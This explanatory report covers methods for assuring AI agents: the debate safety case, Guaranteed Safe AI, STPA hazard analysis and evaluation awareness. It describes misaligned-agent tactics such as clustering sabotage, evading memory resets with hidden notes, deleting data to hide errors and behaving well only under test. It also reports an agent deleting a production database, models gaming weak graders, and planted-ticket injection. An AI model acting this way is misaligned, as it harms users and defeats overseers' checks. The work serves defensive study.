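With the best training, the verifier accepted 96% of the model's answers, and every answer it accepted was correct. It rejected correct answers to 2.6% of the questions because the model could not prove them. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer in this task, but the method gives no worst-case guarantee that the user will get an answer. An attacker who controlled the model could make the verifier reject every answer.

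When s is above zero, soundness still does not mean that an accepted answer is probably right. Suppose s is 1% and a model answers only one in 1,000 very hard questions correctly, with a proof each time. If the verifier also accepts 1% of the wrong answers, the most that s allows, only about 9% of the accepted answers are correct. The verifier's designer can make s as small as necessary by repeating the verification independently.

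The guarantee requires a definition of the correct answer and a verifier that carries out its checks exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that classical theory assumes such a verifier, and that human reviewers don't meet this assumption. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an alternative by Zhang and Sedoc, who assume that a person can confirm valid responses and find errors before reaching a fatigue limit. This assumption may not hold when the verifier is a language model. *Trust but Verify* therefore tests whether questioning by another model separates reliable answers from unreliable ones, and reports strong results in areas of chemistry and physics where the verifier knew enough to keep challenging the prover. These results are useful evidence about how well questioning works on average, but not in the worst case.

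### Low stakes and high stakes

An overseer may not need a guarantee for each decision if no small number of decisions can do much harm. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, defines this situation with three quantities. The most that any single decision can cost is ρ, the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes account of an error is k, and the total number of decisions is T. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, to the order of

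ρ × k × √T

If a decision can cost at most $10 and retraining lags by 100 decisions, the bound over a million decisions is about $1 million, or $1 per decision, ignoring a constant factor. Over 100 million decisions, it falls to 10 cents per decision. If a single decision can destroy a company worth $10 million, the bound over a million decisions is a trillion dollars, which makes it worthless.

The developer keeps training the system on the decisions it actually faces. New kinds of case may cause errors for a while, but training corrects them, and the total harm stays small. Training discourages bad decisions whether they come from a bug, a planted instruction or an unintended aim, so the cause of an error makes little difference.

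This holds only if the training signal correctly marks bad decisions as bad and the system cannot interfere with its own retraining. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for simpler learning problems, and Christiano argues informally that neural networks should behave similarly. He also warns that decisions with low individual stakes can still be unsafe together, because a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people do not understand.

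*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger the sketch considers is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

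The developers train the agent through debate. One model breaks its argument for an answer into smaller claims, another estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and a simulated human judge decides who has done better. The safety case then needs four claims:

1. Training has taught the models to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. Models that play it this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
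3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit ε during use.
4. An agent with this error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues consider an average error rate but assume every remaining error is as harmful as possible. This lets them cover random error and deliberate sabotage together, provided sabotage requires several bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each period, its error rate is 0.1%, and successful sabotage requires ten bad actions. If errors were independent, the chance of ten or more in one period would be about one in nine million.

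A misaligned agent could concentrate its bad actions in a few periods. If the limit applied only to the average over 1,000 periods, the agent could behave perfectly in 990 and take 100 bad actions in each of the other ten. The limit therefore has to hold within each period. Buhl and colleagues also require that the agent cannot coordinate between periods, which is why the developers keep resetting the data centre.

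The simulated judge raises a similar problem. Buhl and colleagues expect its random errors to average out during training, but not its systematic errors, which a misaligned agent could exploit. The agent might also avoid certain successful arguments so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues have only early ideas for ruling this out and accept that the safety case would not be strong with current techniques.

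In high-stakes settings, the third and fourth claims fail because one bad action can cause the unacceptable outcome, and retraining afterwards comes too late. Debating proposed actions before the agent carries them out might help, but Buhl and colleagues do not expect this to solve the problem completely. An overseer can sometimes turn a high-stakes decision into a low-stakes one by adding a separate backup or a delay, such as the 48-hour delay on Railway's dashboard.

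An agent can also ask for help before it acts. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) considers an agent that can ask a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations. The paper proves that both the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks can grow more slowly than the time it spends working, even if some mistakes are irreversible. This is encouraging for a system that follows the algorithm, but a misaligned model might not ask.

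### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that tests alone cannot provide enough confidence in systems that could do great harm. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car might complete a million safe miles and then become less safe because other drivers have started driving more aggressively around it. Testers also have trouble ruling out that a model detects the test and behaves differently during it.

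Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. They compare this with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% a decade.

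The world model can be cautious and allow for more outcomes than are really possible, since a proof that covers all of them also covers what actually happens. For PocketOS, a cautious model might treat every storage volume as live unless a reliable register listed it as unused. The specification would forbid deleting live volumes. The verifier would check that every delete command had to pass through the register, without needing to prove anything about how the agent thinks.

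The proof would not protect the database if the world model left something out. A world model based on Railway's dashboard would have supported a valid proof that customers could reverse any deletion within 48 hours, but the agent used the programming interface, where this was false.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes this objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that the approach moves the problem, because the developer must now show that the world model is accurate enough, and he would rather people spent the time directly on threat modelling. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, compares the approach with the models that structural engineers use to estimate tolerances for buildings and bridges. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the paper's authors, asks how anyone could build a suitably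 cautious model of human psychology. This is a serious difficulty for an agent that talks to people, because if the model allowed for every possible human reaction, the verifier might have to block the agent from speaking.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further, arguing that no general guarantee is available for AI systems in open-ended use. He cites proofs that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every instance. For sufficiently powerful types of system, no procedure can decide in every case whether a system is aligned. He adds that rare failures accumulate when people use a system millions of times, and can spread if the system copies itself. In reply to Dalrymple and colleagues, he points out that their guarantees hold only if the specification and the world model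 are right.

The mathematical results do not rule out a guarantee for a particular system. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs will stop, even though no procedure can decide this for every possible program. A developer can also choose a design that is easier to verify, or verify a small program that controls what the model is allowed to do. The verifier in the divisor experiment never examined the model's internal workings. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions, and that many applications do not need perfect behaviour.

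His objection about the world model is harder to answer. His point about rare failures applies to probabilistic guarantees as well as to consensus sampling. Whether the accumulated failures are tolerable depends on the stakes of each one and whether people can correct it before the next occurs.

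## Can one hazard analysis cover accidents and attacks?

Engineers use hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, to look for overlooked dangers such as Railway's programming interface. Safety engineers and security engineers have mostly searched separately, but they can do much of the work together with a method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis).

Older hazard analyses treat an accident as a chain of failures. An analyst lists the parts of a system, estimates how often each one breaks, and combines the estimates. Leveson and Thomas (2018) object in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents also happen when every part works as specified. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs registered a landing. The sensors also normally gave false signals when the legs unfolded,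 but the software requirements did not mention this. Because the engineers had started the program early to spread the processor's workload, it received the false signals and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

In STPA, an accident is a failure of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a department, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using a model of the process's state. The lander's program had a wrong model, in which the craft had already landed. An intruder who forged the sensor signal could have produced the same command.

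The best safeguard may also be the same for accidents and attacks. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme by making them spin too fast. A mechanical speed limiter works equally well against a hostile program, a software bug or an operator's mistake.

In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) extended the method to cover attacks and called the extension STPA-Sec. Most of the analysis stays the same, but when analysts look for the causes of a dangerous command at the end, they include deliberate ones, such as forged feedback or a blocked signal.

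Young and Leveson start from losses because they want to shift attention from the threat to the system structure that let the threat do damage. A company knows which losses it must prevent and can change its own design, but it usually knows little about who might attack it. The list of possible attackers is long and growing, but one design change may stop many of them, including insiders nobody suspected. Yu (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, compares this to reinforcing a castle's walls without caring who the enemy is. However, how strong the defenses must be still depends on who is attacking.

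### The deleted database, step by step

STPA has four steps. Analysts first list the losses that the people with a stake in the system want to prevent. For PocketOS, the list might be:

- L-1: Car-rental firms lose their booking records.
- L-2: Car-rental firms cannot serve customers who have booked.
- L-3: Outsiders obtain customers' personal data.

They then list hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. Two would be enough here:

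- H-1: The system cannot supply the current bookings within an hour (L-1, L-2).
- H-2: People without permission can read customer data (L-3).

Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a component in a hazard or using words such as "accidental" and "unintended". "The agent accidentally deletes the database" would be a poorly worded hazard because it would steer the analysis towards one cause. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint that the design must enforce. For H-1, the constraint is that the system must always be able to supply the current bookings within an hour.

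The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system. A simple version for PocketOS has three levels:

| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Agent | Tasks, permissions, orders to stop | Reports and logs |
| Agent | Programming interface | Create, change or delete a volume | Confirmations and error messages |
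| Programming interface | Stored data | Carry out each valid command | Status of each volume |

Even this rough version shows the two weaknesses behind the real incident: a token with too many permissions and an interface that left the programmer no time to stop a deletion.

In the third step, analysts take each command and look for unsafe control actions, meaning cases in which it leads to a hazard because a controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or prolongs it wrongly. For the delete command, they might find these:

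| Problem | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The agent deletes the volume that holds the live bookings. | H-1 |
| Withheld | The agent leaves a discarded copy of customer data on an open server. | H-2 |
| Mistimed | The agent deletes an old volume before it has finished copying the bookings to a new one. | H-1 |
| Prolonged | The agent clears out staging volumes and carries on into live ones. | H-1 |

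The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could happen. Deleting the live volume has at least three causal scenarios, which differ in whose model is wrong.

The agent's model of the storage is wrong whether the cause is error, such as mistaking the live volume for a staging one, or manipulation, such as a misleading support ticket. But with manipulation, somebody wrote the false information on purpose and can rewrite it if the first version fails.

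If the cause is misalignment, the agent deletes the live volume to hide its past errors, and its model of the storage may be accurate. The programmer has a mistaken model of the agent, having assumed it had no such aim when granting its permissions.

Analysts also look for safe commands that have no effect. At PocketOS, a command to restore the bookings from backup would have failed, because the backups were on the deleted volume. Such scenarios are much easier to find after an incident than before one, so this example illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

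### Which safeguards work against all three causes

Some safeguards work whatever the cause, and others address only one scenario:

| Safeguard | Error | Manipulation | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token that cannot delete volumes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate backups that staff regularly test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear labels on live and staging volumes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| A filter for planted instructions | No | Yes | No |
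| A search for hidden aims in the model | No | No | Yes |

The safeguards in the top two rows act on the command or its consequences, so they do not depend on why the agent sent it. They are the natural place to start, but recent incidents suggest companies often neglect them. Antipov presented the Claude Opus 5 deletion as a lesson in the harm unlimited permissions can cause. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season.

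However, a safeguard with a "yes" in each column may need to be stronger for some causes than for others. Limited permissions stop an honest mistake if the agent's own token cannot delete anything. But the PocketOS agent took its token from an unrelated file, and an agent that wanted to delete the data would search harder. To stop that agent, the company would have to keep every powerful token out of the agent's reach.

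Keeping a backup elsewhere and practising a restore every month may be enough to recover from an accident. To recover from a deliberate deletion, the company also has to keep the backup where the agent's credentials cannot reach it. It should keep older backups too, in case someone has been corrupting the records slowly and the latest backups contain the damage.

### Fire doors and stranded cars

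A measure against accidents can make an attack easier, and a measure against attacks can make an accident more likely. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, list four possible relationships between safety and security: one may depend on the other, they may reinforce each other, they may conflict, or they may be independent.

Fire safety and security can conflict in an electrically locked door. If the lock releases when the power fails, people can escape a fire, but a burglar can get in by cutting the power. If it stays locked, it keeps the burglar out but may trap people inside. Builders often solve this with a bar that opens the door only from the inside, which works because the people escaping are inside and the burglar is outside.

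Leveson and Thomas describe a conflict that nobody noticed in advance. A car-rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the movement of the boats triggered the device, which worked as intended and disabled the cars. They could not drive off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

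An AI system faces the locked-door problem if a monitor must approve each of an agent's commands and the monitor crashes. If the commands still go through, an attacker who can crash the monitor can use the agent unsupervised. Blocking every command means that the same attacker, or an ordinary software fault, can shut down the business. For an agent that dispatches ambulances, stopping may be the more dangerous choice. A designer could let the agent keep reading and restoring data but make deletions wait until the monitor recovers. This resembles the door with a bar on the inside, but sorting an agent's commands into safe and dangerous ones is harder than telling the inside of a building from the outside.

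Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, classify common conflicts between safety and security and look for solutions in defence in depth (several layers of protection), which both fields already practise. If the safety and security teams work separately, each can approve a measure that defeats the other's. A joint analysis at least reveals these conflicts while the design is still easy to change.

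### Other joint methods and the likelihood of attack

STPA-Sec gives no probability for any scenario. Several other joint methods do rate how likely an attack is, though in different ways.

FMVEA (Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis) grew out of a standard safety method in which engineers record how each component could fail. According to Yu, FMVEA adds vulnerabilities, attackers and an attack probability. SAHARA, a method from the car industry, scores a threat by the resources and know-how it requires and by the severity of the result. These scores are a rough substitute for likelihood. They may stay accurate longer than a guess about the attacker's plans, but they become outdated when a new tool makes an attack easier.

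A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and branches down into the combinations of failures that could cause it. *Integrating Security Concerns into Safety Analysis of Embedded Systems* (Steiner, 2016) uses a modular form of fault tree to include attacks in the same analysis. Analysts can then see combinations of an attack and an accident, but they need to calculate the probabilities carefully. Suppose PocketOS loses its bookings only if someone deletes the volume and the backup fails. If the chance of a deletion is 1% a year and the backup independently fails 2% of the time, the chance of losing the bookings is 0.02% a year. An attacker who deletes the volume will probably go after the backup as well, so the analyst needs to replace the 2% with the chance that this attacker can reach the backup.

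Yu also describes STPA-SafeSec, in which Friedberg and colleagues combined STPA and STPA-Sec, added explicit security constraints and linked the abstract control structure to the real components. That link addresses a practical weakness of STPA: a diagram with a box labelled "programming interface" does not show which server an attacker could break into. *SAFE and Secure* instead combines a model of attackers with a classification of faults. Analysts record an error's immediate effect on a component separately from its cause, much as Lincoln and Rushby classified faults by what the receivers see.

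### Hazard analyses of AI systems

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company. The agent can read and change the company's code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, then focused on the agent stealing the company's code.

Two of the unsafe control actions show how well one analysis can cover both accidents and chosen failures. The company resets the agent's memory so that it cannot carry plans from one task to the next. The reset may fail, for instance because of a software bug, which is a systematic fault. Or the reset may work while the agent leaves itself notes in the company's files, which could be deliberate evasion. In both cases the agent keeps information that the reset was meant to remove.

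Mylius also examined a delay in shutting the agent down after it tries to send data out, and traced one possible cause to the conflict between research progress and security. Evaluating the model alone would not reveal this cause. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. But the study only demonstrates the method on a published scenario, and it recommends that a company test STPA on a real system and compare the results with the risks it has already found.

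*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) contains a table of prompts for analysts of systems that include AI. In its main arrangement, a person is the controller and the AI is part of the process that the person controls. One scenario describes a misaligned AI that obeys commands, including an order to shut down, only when they do not interfere with its own goals. The cause is classified as a failure of the controller's model of the AI, because the person is wrong about the AI's goals.

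This shows that STPA can cover misalignment without special treatment. But Barrett and colleagues excluded malicious people and collusion between AI systems from their scope, so the table covers error and misalignment but not manipulation. They also leave open whether their framework would apply to an AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if no effective control structure is possible for such a system, the analysis could still be useful by showing designers that they should not build it.

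*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) uses three methods to analyse a coding agent at a composite leading AI company, based on public documents from several developers. Its findings are therefore possible weaknesses that may not exist at any particular developer.

One of the methods was STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which checks whether a plan makes sense before anyone builds the system. It revealed about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The published documents describe four important tasks, including pausing or restricting a model, without specifying who performs them. They name someone who can expand a model's use before an audit, but no one who can reduce it.

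Using STPA, Carlucci and colleagues found that a correct order to stop the agent can still arrive too late if the warning sits in a queue or the company takes too long to decide. One gap they found with STECA concerned a 30-minute monitoring delay. That may be too long given how fast an agent acts, since the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

One analysis of AI oversight used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to examine how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to create a danger when nothing has failed. It found three patterns. Staff gradually grant exceptions and remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, which weakens several safeguards at once. Monitors tuned to one model stay in place when the company switches to a new one. Reviewers read the agent's explanation of its code first and then tend to confirm it without judging the code independently.

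None of these patterns requires bad intent. Carlucci and colleagues point out that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that adapts its behaviour to escape monitoring. A misaligned agent could still exploit the same patterns, for example by writing persuasive explanations for harmful code. FRAM can therefore help an overseer find weaknesses that an opponent might use, but the overseer needs another method to work out how the opponent would use them.

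Carlucci and colleagues also ran into a conflict between safety and security. They want companies to disclose figures such as alert response times, but these figures would help an attacker. They propose that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

### A wargame with drones

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, reports the most direct test of STPA-Sec on an AI system. In its wargame, a swarm of drones guards a military base, and one person supervises the swarm through an AI agent. A blue team used STPA-Sec to predict attacks and choose defences, and a red team used a modified version to plan attacks without full knowledge of the system.

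Both teams listed the same four losses, although the blue team put loss of life first and the red team put the loss of sensitive information first. Their hazards were also similar, but the blue team missed one, a drone that becomes uncontrollable. The red team then came up with 21 attacks:

| Result | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| Relevant to the system | 20 |
| Not anticipated by the blue team | 11 |
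| Successful | 3 |
| Partially successful | 7 |
| Unsuccessful | 11 |

In one attack, intruders disguised themselves as friendly troops. It failed because the blue team identified its own troops by printed markers that a camera can recognise. In another, the intruders used ambiguous signals to draw a drone away from its route, and the blue team had no defence. A third used printed patterns to hide people from image-recognition software. The researchers could not settle its outcome in the exercise and called for practical tests.

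Walsh and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws. Some of the red team's attacks support this. A deer could draw a drone away just as a decoy could, and the list of attacks includes a collision with a building in bad weather. Other attacks, such as using mirrors to fool a drone's distance sensor, are unlikely to have an accidental equivalent. The red team also planned to strike when the sensors were already working badly, so an attacker may wait for an accidental failure and exploit it.

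The result for STPA-Sec is mixed. The blue team anticipated almost half of the attacks but missed the rest, even though its opponents used a version of the same method. No team used a different method, so the exercise cannot show whether STPA-Sec is better than the alternatives.

### Gaps, judgement and missing probabilities

The main criticism of STPA-Sec is that it inherits too much from safety engineering. In *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis*, Schmittner, Ma and Puschner (2016) applied it to a hybrid vehicle's battery management system. According to Yu, they found that it gave little guidance on deliberate causes, left out data exchanges not directly connected to controlling the process, and could miss breaches of confidentiality.

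As in the AI attacks described earlier, a planted ticket could make an agent copy private data to a place where the attacker can read it. This wouldn't change any bookings, so an analyst who looked only at commands that change the database would find nothing wrong.

Torkildson and colleagues tested a remedy on a three-metre model of an autonomous ship. They supplemented STPA-Sec with a data-flow diagram, which traces where information travels, and found five more threats, mostly involving missing encryption. With four other techniques, they found between zero and two more threats each. They also found more safety risks when they analysed security first, but they had already analysed the same boat in the usual order, so some of the additional findings may have come from knowing it better.

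Yu proposes a version of STPA-Sec built around data flows from the start. This focus answers much of the criticism about confidentiality, although an analyst can list a data leak as a loss even without it. It helps less with choosing which attacks to consider, because that still depends on knowing what attackers can do.

The results also depend on who performs the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably draw the system differently and find different hazards, but they reply that the method makes these judgements visible so that others can check them. An analyst links each scenario to an unsafe control action, a hazard and a loss, and a reviewer can follow the links in either direction. Following them helps to expose mistakes in what the analyst wrote down, but is less likely to reveal a missing hazard, such as the one the blue team overlooked.

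Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios the others did and many more, at lower cost. That is encouraging, but they developed and teach the method. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents. Those incidents concerned a service's reliability, so the trial is better evidence about accidents than about attacks.

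The lack of probabilities is deliberate. Leveson and Thomas argue that a probability of failure makes sense only for random events, and that software and people do not fail randomly. Such estimates can also be falsely reassuring. The maker of one aircraft battery calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Carlucci and colleagues likewise declined to rank their findings, because estimates from public documents would look more precise than they were.

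An overseer with a limited budget still has to decide what to fix first. STPA lets analysts rank scenarios by the losses they lead to, but at PocketOS error, manipulation and misalignment all lead to the same loss, so the ranking cannot help the company choose between clearer labels, a filter for planted instructions and a search for hidden aims. To choose, the company would have to find out how often its agents confuse one volume with another, how easily a stranger can get them to read a ticket, and whether the model has any aim that a deletion would serve.

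## Does a safety case built for random faults hold for a misaligned or manipulated model?

In safety-critical industries, a safety case is the argument that a system's remaining risk is acceptable, made after a hazard analysis has listed the ways the system could cause harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Healthcare, car-making and high-rise building have since adopted them.

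A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "staff can restore the bookings after a deletion". The evidence might be the records of fifty restore drills. The argument is the reason the drills support the claim, for example that they used the same backups and staff as a real emergency would. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the claim even if the evidence is accurate, such as every drill having taken place on a quiet weekday morning.

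Suppose PocketOS had written a safety case for its agent in the style of those for machinery. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely sends a wrong delete command. | 300,000 trials without one | 1 in 100,000 tasks |
| A confirmation step stops wrong commands. | Trial deletions, 99% of which it stopped | 1 in 100 |
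| Staff can restore the bookings from backup. | Restore drills, 98% of which succeeded | 1 in 50 |

Multiplying the three figures gives one loss of bookings per 500 million tasks. If the agent performs ten million tasks a year, the chance of a loss in any one year is about 2%.

The multiplication assumes that the tests represent real use, failures are independent, past rates predict future rates, redundancy multiplies safety, and the failing part does not react to the checks. Engineers can often defend all five assumptions for a pump or a relay, but some are doubtful for an AI agent even when nobody intends any harm.

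### Rates for hardware, rigour for design

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, already restricts what engineers can prove with failure rates. It distinguishes random hardware failures, which happen at unpredictable times as parts degrade, from systematic failures. A systematic failure follows from a definite cause, and only a change to the design, manufacture, procedures or documentation can remove it.

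For random hardware failures, engineers calculate a failure rate from data on the parts and compare it with a target. The standard sets these targets at four safety integrity levels. At level 1, a protective system that rarely has to act may fail between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed. At level 4, the range is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

For systematic failures, the level determines how rigorously people must develop and check the system. At higher levels, the standard recommends more demanding techniques, such as specifying the software mathematically, and requires assessors who are more independent of the developers.

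Software doesn't wear out, so the standard treats its failures as systematic, and an agent's tendency to confuse staging with production would count as systematic too. An annex does let engineers draw statistical conclusions from software tests, but only under conditions close to the premises above. The test data must match the demands of real operation, the runs must be independent, and the testers must be able to detect every failure.

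A misaligned model does not fit this scheme well. Its aim is a systematic fault because it arose in training, so the natural remedy would be a more rigorous development process. But the techniques recommended for conventional software reflect decades of experience, and nobody has a comparable list of training methods that reliably prevent unintended aims. The scheme mostly does not cover attackers, and the 2010 edition calls for a separate analysis of security threats where malicious action is reasonably foreseeable.

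### What 300,000 clean trials can support

If an agent fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all go well is (1 - p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 - p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ -ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

With 300,000 clean trials, the bound is one in 100,000, the strictest figure in level 4. One failure would raise it to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 in 100,000. The company would then need about 474,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring the bound back down to one in 100,000.

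The amount of testing the rule requires quickly becomes impractical. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered the target for critical aircraft functions, which is one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. No manufacturer could confirm that by testing. They also showed that if someone starts with no strong opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for some time without failing, they should expect only an even chance that it will run that long again without failing.

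The same reasoning applies to tasks. If every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible at the outset, the chance that the next m tasks all go well after n clean trials is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 300,000 clean trials, the chance of another 300,000 without a failure is about 50%, and the chance of a year of ten million tasks without one is about 3%. PocketOS should therefore expect at least one wrong delete command and rely on the confirmation step and the backups to deal with it.

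Other evidence can improve these odds, such as a very simple design or a good record with similar programs. But Littlewood and Strigini found that a feasible amount of testing can leave an assessor confident of an extremely low failure rate only if the assessor was almost as confident before testing. This limit applies even when there is no adversary and the tests represent real use perfectly.

### The premises one at a time

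The table assumes a misaligned or manipulated model that is capable enough to exploit the weakness in question. If the model cannot tell when it is being tested, for instance, more of the original safety case still holds.

| Premise | Misaligned model | Manipulated model | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests represent real use | Fails if the model can tell a test from real use | Fails if the tests leave out what an attacker would send | Trials by skilled attackers, and tests that closely copy real use |
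| Failures are independent | Fails, because copies of the model share its aim | Fails, because one planted text can reach many copies | A count of separate causes instead of separate runs |
| Past rates predict future rates | Survives only while the model's abilities and opportunities stay the same | Survives only until someone finds a new attack | An expiry date, and a list of events that void the case sooner |
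| Redundancy multiplies safety | Survives across layers that the model cannot influence | Survives across layers that the attacker cannot reach | Limits and backups outside the agent's control |
| The failing part does not react to the checks | Fails if the model knows about them | Fails, because the attacker reacts even if the model does not | An assumed opponent who knows everything about the checks except a stated secret |

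### Tests that a model recognises

Gaps in the tests weaken a safety case even without an opponent. If 1% of real tasks are of a kind the trials left out, the clean trials put no limit on the failure rate among those tasks. The upper bound on the failure rate across all tasks then rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 100. An attacker who knows of the gap will send tasks of that kind on purpose.

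One replacement is to hire people to attack the agent, and to apply the 3/n rule to attackers instead of tasks. Suppose 300 testers each try to make the agent delete the live volume and all of them fail. At 95% confidence, no more than about 1% of similar attackers would succeed. If 100 such attackers tried in a year, the chance that at least one succeeded could still be as high as 63%. The figure also holds only if the testers are as skilled, patient and well equipped as the real attackers, which is hard to establish.

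Misaligned models raise a different problem, called evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is, or may be, under test. A model with an unintended aim could behave well in every trial because it expected to be tested. The premise would then fail even if the testers had copied the mix of real tasks exactly.

Current models often notice when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own assessment in November was similar. According to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low, but added that the model voiced suspicion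 of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

On the pessimistic assumption that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test and never suspects one in real use, only the trials without suspicion would count as evidence. If the model suspected a test in 96% of trials, PocketOS's 300,000 trials would shrink to 12,000 and the upper bound would rise from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000, while at 100% there would be no bound.

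This is probably too pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway. It may also suspect tests in real use, which would make the trials more representative than they seem. An overseer needs to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behavior, and there is much less published data on that. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model. Anthropic had looked for internal signs that the model regarded a situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the card gives little information about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

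In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another blogger, peralice (2026), measured the effect directly on Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. The experiment used a honeypot, a scenario that tempts a model to misbehave, here by taking an illegitimate shortcut. When peralice added one line to the prompt identifying the scenario as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs with a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

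If PocketOS applied that fivefold drop as a correction factor, its bound would move from one in 100,000 to about one in 20,000. But the drop comes from a single scenario, and peralice describes the work as very tentative. Both versions of the prompt were also tests, so the model may have behaved somewhat better than usual in each. Another finding is more worrying for anyone who relies on honeypots. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's honeypots, a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. But it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task, and overall it seemed to overclaim and exploit weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5.

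AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities, who disagreed about whether honeypots give meaningful evidence of misalignment. A failed test, at least, seems to lose little of its value as evidence when the model suspects a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated an AISI cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even in such cases. A model that can mistake real people for simulated ones in a test might make the same mistake in use.

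### One cause behind many failures

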